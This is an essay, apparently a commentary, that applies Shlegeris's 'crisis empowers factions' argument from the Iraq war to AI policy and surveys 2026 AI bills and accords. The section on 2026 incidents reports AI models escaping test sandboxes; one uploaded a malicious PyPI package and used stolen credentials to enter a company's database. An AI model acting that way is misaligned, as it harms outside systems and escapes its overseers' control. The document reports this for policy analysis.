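Shlegeris thinks the failure badly hurt the war's supporters, but he is puzzled that this took so long. By the November 2004 election, it was fairly clear that Iraq had no WMD. He would have expected John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, to say that such an egregious error disqualified Bush from being president. Kerry's criticism was much milder, probably in part because he had voted in the Senate to authorise the war.

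Pew's 2023 review reports that in the 2004 exit polls, 51% of voters approved of the decision to go to war, and 85% of them voted for Bush. Of the 45% who disapproved, 87% voted for Kerry. Voters who had turned against the war did punish Bush for it, but there were too few of them to defeat him. The question is then why half the voters still approved of the war.

A majority of voters thought the war was going badly, and those who did heavily favoured Kerry, according to The Seattle Times' *Exit poll* (2004). Some people must have disliked how the war was going but still thought it had been right to start it. Messages about missing weapons would have had to change their minds about whether it was right to start the war.

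One LessWrong commenter said this was difficult because people had supported the war for many different reasons, which events discredited at different times. Supporters who wanted to spread democracy or frighten America's enemies didn't have to change their minds just because there were no weapons. Pew's October 2002 survey supports this. Only 13% of those who favored military action mentioned nuclear, chemical or biological weapons when asked for their most important reasons. Slightly more said they wanted to prevent future terrorism or simply to get rid of Saddam.

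The public was also slow to absorb the news about the weapons. Smeltz cites a June 2003 poll in which 69% believed Iraq had WMD when the war began, and only 37% thought the government had deliberately exaggerated. The final report on the weapons came out just a month before the election.

A commenter who voted in 2004 remembered that it felt "really really impossible" for Democrats to oppose the war, because their political opponents would accuse them of not supporting the troops. He thought the country had gone somewhat insane after 9/11 and wanted revenge. Other readers agreed there was a taboo, and one said people treated predictions of failure as siding against America. Polls can't easily test this, but Pew found that 75% of the war's supporters thought politicians who opposed it were doing so for political reasons. The war's opponents were just as cynical about politicians who supported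 it. Voters could easily have suspected the same of a candidate who had voted for the war and then denounced it.

Another commenter blamed the war's critics for calling Bush a war criminal and his supporters warmongers instead of trying to persuade people. This may be true of some activists, but it doesn't explain Kerry's caution. One reader didn't remember Democrats avoiding the subject, and recalled that "where are the WMD" came up often in the campaign.

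The commenter who voted in 2004 added that Kerry nearly won, perhaps because he avoided a stronger stance, and that the worst of the war was still to come. Both points fit the numbers well. Smeltz notes that support for the war was about half in 2004 and about a third by 2007. It fell as the occupation went wrong and did not suddenly collapse when the weapons failed to appear.

Bush could also run on terrorism. Moore reports in *Moral Values Important in the 2004 Exit Polls* that 19% of voters picked terrorism from a list as the issue that mattered most, and 86% of them voted for Bush. Only 15% picked Iraq, and about three-quarters of those voted for Kerry. CBS News concluded that terrorism and moral values had largely offset Kerry's advantages on other issues. The list may have understated Iraq's importance, because when Pew Research Center let voters answer in their own words after the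 election, 27% named Iraq or the war and only 9% named terrorism or security. But many of that 27% presumably still supported the war.

### The bill arrives

Hillary Clinton had also voted for the war as a senator, and her vote hurt her when she ran for the Democratic nomination in 2008. Barack Obama, who was not in the Senate in 2002 and had opposed the war early on, kept contrasting his position with her vote, and he won. This supports Shlegeris's explanation for Kerry's mildness, since Obama could make the attack that Kerry could not. But Obama also had the advantage of addressing Democrats, at a time when the war was much less popular.

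The war mattered less in the general election against the Republican John McCain, because a financial crisis dominated the campaign. In the exit polls, 63% of voters named the economy as the most important issue and 10% named Iraq. The evidence is therefore stronger for Shlegeris's claim that the war hurt Clinton and helped Obama within their party than it would be for a claim that the war made Obama president. Shlegeris also counts the Republican establishment among the losers and Bernie Sanders among the winners. Bush, who decided to invade, served two full terms.

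## Would an AI catastrophe work the same way?

Buck Shlegeris says only that an AI catastrophe might make extreme policy responses politically possible, and that the factions it empowers might handle them badly. In his one example, a disaster caused by AI misuse gives more influence to people who worry about an intelligence explosion and AI takeover, but he doesn't explain how.

### From a misuse disaster to limits on AI research

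Suppose terrorists use an AI model to help design a virus, and thousands of people die. The obvious responses are to hunt down the terrorists, make AI companies block such requests and make firms that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. These would do little to prevent AI takeover, because the model did what its users asked. People who fear takeover want other policies, such as limits on training more capable models or on using AI to do AI research.

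People worried about AI takeover could still gain influence. They already argue that AI can be extremely dangerous and that companies shouldn't decide alone how fast to improve it, and a catastrophe that killed thousands would make both claims much easier to believe. Officials would also wonder what terrorists could do with the next model, much as Cheney worried about smallpox after the September 11 attacks. Once officials were thinking about more capable models, it wouldn't be a big step for them to consider takeover too.

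But the same disaster would suit other factions too. Some people would want to ban models that anyone can download, and others would want intelligence agencies to monitor what users ask. Still others would say America needs stronger AI for its own defence and should build it faster, nearly the opposite of what the people in Shlegeris's example want.

Shlegeris also doesn't say how this faction, which is close to his own, might fail. The purge of the Baath Party suggests that it might write a blunt rule in a hurry and apply it to the wrong people. For instance, an emergency law might halt work at companies that report problems with their models and miss those that keep quiet.

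One reader of the LessWrong version thought the biggest non-existential risk from AI was persuasion, including the manipulation of how people shop and vote. The kind of policy window Shlegeris describes needs a shock like 9/11, and persuasion could do a lot of damage without causing one.

### A shock that helped the other side

DylanRMatthews, the EA Forum commenter who liked the faction argument, applied it to an AI shock that had already happened. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones and seemed to have needed much less computing power. The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Matthews thought many people made good arguments that DeepSeek's success strengthened the case for these controls, because each chip is worth more if a company can do more with it. But Matthews thought the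 shock probably helped Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and others who wanted fewer controls, because it made President Biden's policies look "feckless".

What happened next fits this only partly, because the Trump administration tightened the controls before it loosened them. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. In May it scrapped a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In July, three days before Matthews commented, Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales to China, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. The loosening came during trade negotiations with China and a lot of lobbying by Huang, so it's hard to know how much DeepSeek contributed.

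Huang's good fortune also didn't last. Members of both parties attacked him at hearings in December 2026 over Nvidia chips that had reached China through a company called Megaspeed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). He said he had not known about the diversion.

If Matthews is right, a shock can reduce a faction's influence even when that faction has the better argument about it. People who worry about AI takeover therefore can't assume that an AI disaster would help them.

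### Villains and accidents

A reader of the LessWrong version thought the analogy was good but not perfect. After 9/11, anyone who doubted the response risked being asked whether they wanted to do nothing about the attacks. The reader expected less of this moral pressure after an AI disaster, because it would probably look like an accident in which someone might have been reckless but nobody was clearly evil. The reader compared it to the 2011 Wenzhou train crash and the 2018 collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa. Judging by the Wikipedia article on the bridge, its collapse had led to a lot of blame but no effort to invest more in infrastructure.

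Both accidents had consequences beyond blame. At Wenzhou, a high-speed train ran into the back of another after lightning damaged signalling equipment, and 40 people died. The Chinese government cut train speeds, suspended approval of new lines and ordered safety inspections. In 2013 it abolished the railway ministry, which had both run and regulated the railways. The crash was at most one cause of the abolition, because reformers had wanted it for years and the ministry also had enormous debts and a corruption scandal that began before the crash.

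The Genoa collapse killed 43 people. Italy then wrote new guidelines for inspecting old bridges and set up a national agency for road and railway safety, which took about two years to start work. The Five Star Movement, a populist party then in government, wanted to take the motorways away from the private company that ran them. In 2022 a consortium led by a state-owned lender bought the company.

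Accidents can therefore also give people a chance to pursue policy aims they already had. But both governments directed their responses at the industry where the accident happened. After an attack, a government has an enemy and can broaden its definition of that enemy, as Bush did when he extended it from al-Qaeda to states that might help terrorists.

This objection hardly affects Shlegeris's own example, since a misuse disaster would have a villain, but it does create a problem for the faction in that example. A terrorist attack would cause the most anger, though much of it would be directed at the terrorists. A disaster in which an AI system acted against its developers would support fears of takeover much more directly, but people might treat it as an industrial accident and blame the company.

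### Powers that outlast the emergency

Another LessWrong reader feared that an AI incident could trigger a new Patriot Act, and that it could go much deeper under an administration with "zero qualms". Congress passed the original within seven weeks of 9/11. The law expanded the government's surveillance powers, and the Justice Department had wanted several of its provisions before the attacks.

The Patriot Act is in some ways a better precedent for AI policy than the invasion of Iraq. It was a domestic law, Congress passed it quickly, and officials already had many of the ideas ready. It also shows how long emergency powers can last. Congress set many of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent in 2006. The government also used the act to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a practice Congress did not end until 2015.

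The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that this is how American government has generally grown. In a war or depression, the public demands action, and officials take on new powers. They give up only some of these powers when the crisis ends, so the government stays larger than it would otherwise have been. Higgs called this a ratchet. The new agencies survive, courts have approved the new powers, and people have got used to them. He also describes an exception, the depression of the 1890s, when the federal government grew little because its leaders thought it shouldn't intervene.

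A LessWrong commenter agreed with Shlegeris that a crisis would raise the profile of certain policies, but cited Higgs to explain why they were less sure the result would be beneficial. If Higgs is right, bad AI rules adopted in a panic would be hard to get rid of. Good ones might last too, which would matter to people who think AI will stay dangerous long after the public stops worrying about a particular disaster.

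### The incidents of 2026

A year after the post, AI companies began to disclose incidents in which their models had broken into real computer systems. OpenAI was the first, saying on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days later and added a fourth incident in September.

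In all four of Anthropic's incidents, its Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In its September assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic found that the model had ignored evidence that the systems were real and had pursued its task recklessly. It found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had goals beyond its task.

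These incidents were far smaller than 9/11, and Anthropic did not report that they hurt anyone, so they are only a weak test of Shlegeris's argument. They do show how people can use the same events to argue for different policies.

The direct fix was to keep test environments off the internet, which Anthropic believed would have prevented its incidents. But it also cited the incidents as a reason to support "pacing", meaning deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. Its tests before release had not shown that the models would behave so badly, and it wanted more time for safety research to catch up. This response goes beyond the literal harm, although Anthropic did explain the connection.

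Others wanted the government to take over more of the job. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a wide range of other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They argued that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts showed the need for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and that Congress should let states go further. Three days earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the Democratic senator Schiff (2026) had pointed to developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He wanted a law to put independent monitors inside AI companies.

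It's much harder to show that the incidents caused any particular bill. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Two days is very little time to write a bill, so its sponsors had probably started before the disclosure, though the timing suggests a connection and the headline of Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, mentions both the bill and the hack.

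The same is true of the FRONTIER Act, which members introduced that day to require audits and incident reports from the largest AI developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two of the act's backers, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had already put out a draft AI bill on 4 June. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte justifies the act by pointing to how fast AI is advancing and does not mention the hack. If the incidents helped these bills, they probably did so by drawing more attention to ideas that already existed.

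The White House initially responded with the policy it already preferred. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration has since become stricter. In December, a White House group called the SI Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues think the administration's approach already amounts to approving models before release.

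The people who sound most like the faction in Shlegeris's example run AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI improving itself, and pacing. The speed limits are aimed at an intelligence explosion. Amodei opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. His main reason for slowing down is that AI is overtaking people in one field after another, which would be worrying even if there had been no incidents.

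On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big companies could absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses making small custom models could not. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) note that advocates of AI safety also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify. They add that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September.

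Amodei and his peers don't have the access that Wolfowitz had. They can get a meeting at the White House, but they hold no office and have an obvious commercial interest in the rules. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the current AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". A disaster caused by one of their own models would presumably weaken their position further, though it might also strengthen the case they had been making for limits on AI.

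### Plans for the day after

Davidmanheim, the EA Forum commenter, thought clear plans for governing AI after a "warning shot" could be hugely valuable, but that there was very little good work on them. A warning shot is a harmful event that alerts people to a bigger danger. When another reader asked how to get better plans, he suggested persuading funders to pay people to sketch out possible futures and treaties that could work. He added that the project should ideally be based at a prestigious institution.

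*Our current big stupid*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar complaint. It asks what the world could do if 40% of people were as scared of losing control of AI as the post's readers are, and whether anyone has a plan for that. It suggests treating the manufacture of AI chips like uranium enrichment, and studying the supply chain now to find where governments could control it.

One LessWrong commenter expected a surprise to be followed by a fight over who had predicted it and who should decide what to do. The commenter advised preparing by making predictions, finding allies, refining arguments and writing plans. Another commenter added that hosting good happy hours in Washington was "surprisingly influential".

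There are more plans now than when Manheim complained. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Shlegeris used to work, published a draft international agreement to limit the training of powerful AI and monitor the chips it needs. By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had also written three major bills on the most advanced AI, though none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, but they differ in how far they go:

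- **The revised FRONTIER Act** relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Schiff, also uses independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

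The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what people worried about an intelligence explosion would want. Hashim and colleagues think its limits would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. That would have seemed extreme a few years ago, but it is now in a draft that Congress could take up after a disaster.

A bill drafted in advance can still be a bad one. Anthropic had circulated its own bill to lawmakers in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought the policy window "feels wide open", but that a weak law could make stronger rules less likely later. In this version of Shlegeris's second possibility, the faction wastes its chance by asking for too little.

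The bills at least specify which department would be in charge, which might protect them from what happened to the State Department's plans for Iraq. But they would take time to carry out. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the act in response to a disaster, the secretary might have to decide which models to stop before the evaluators were in place.
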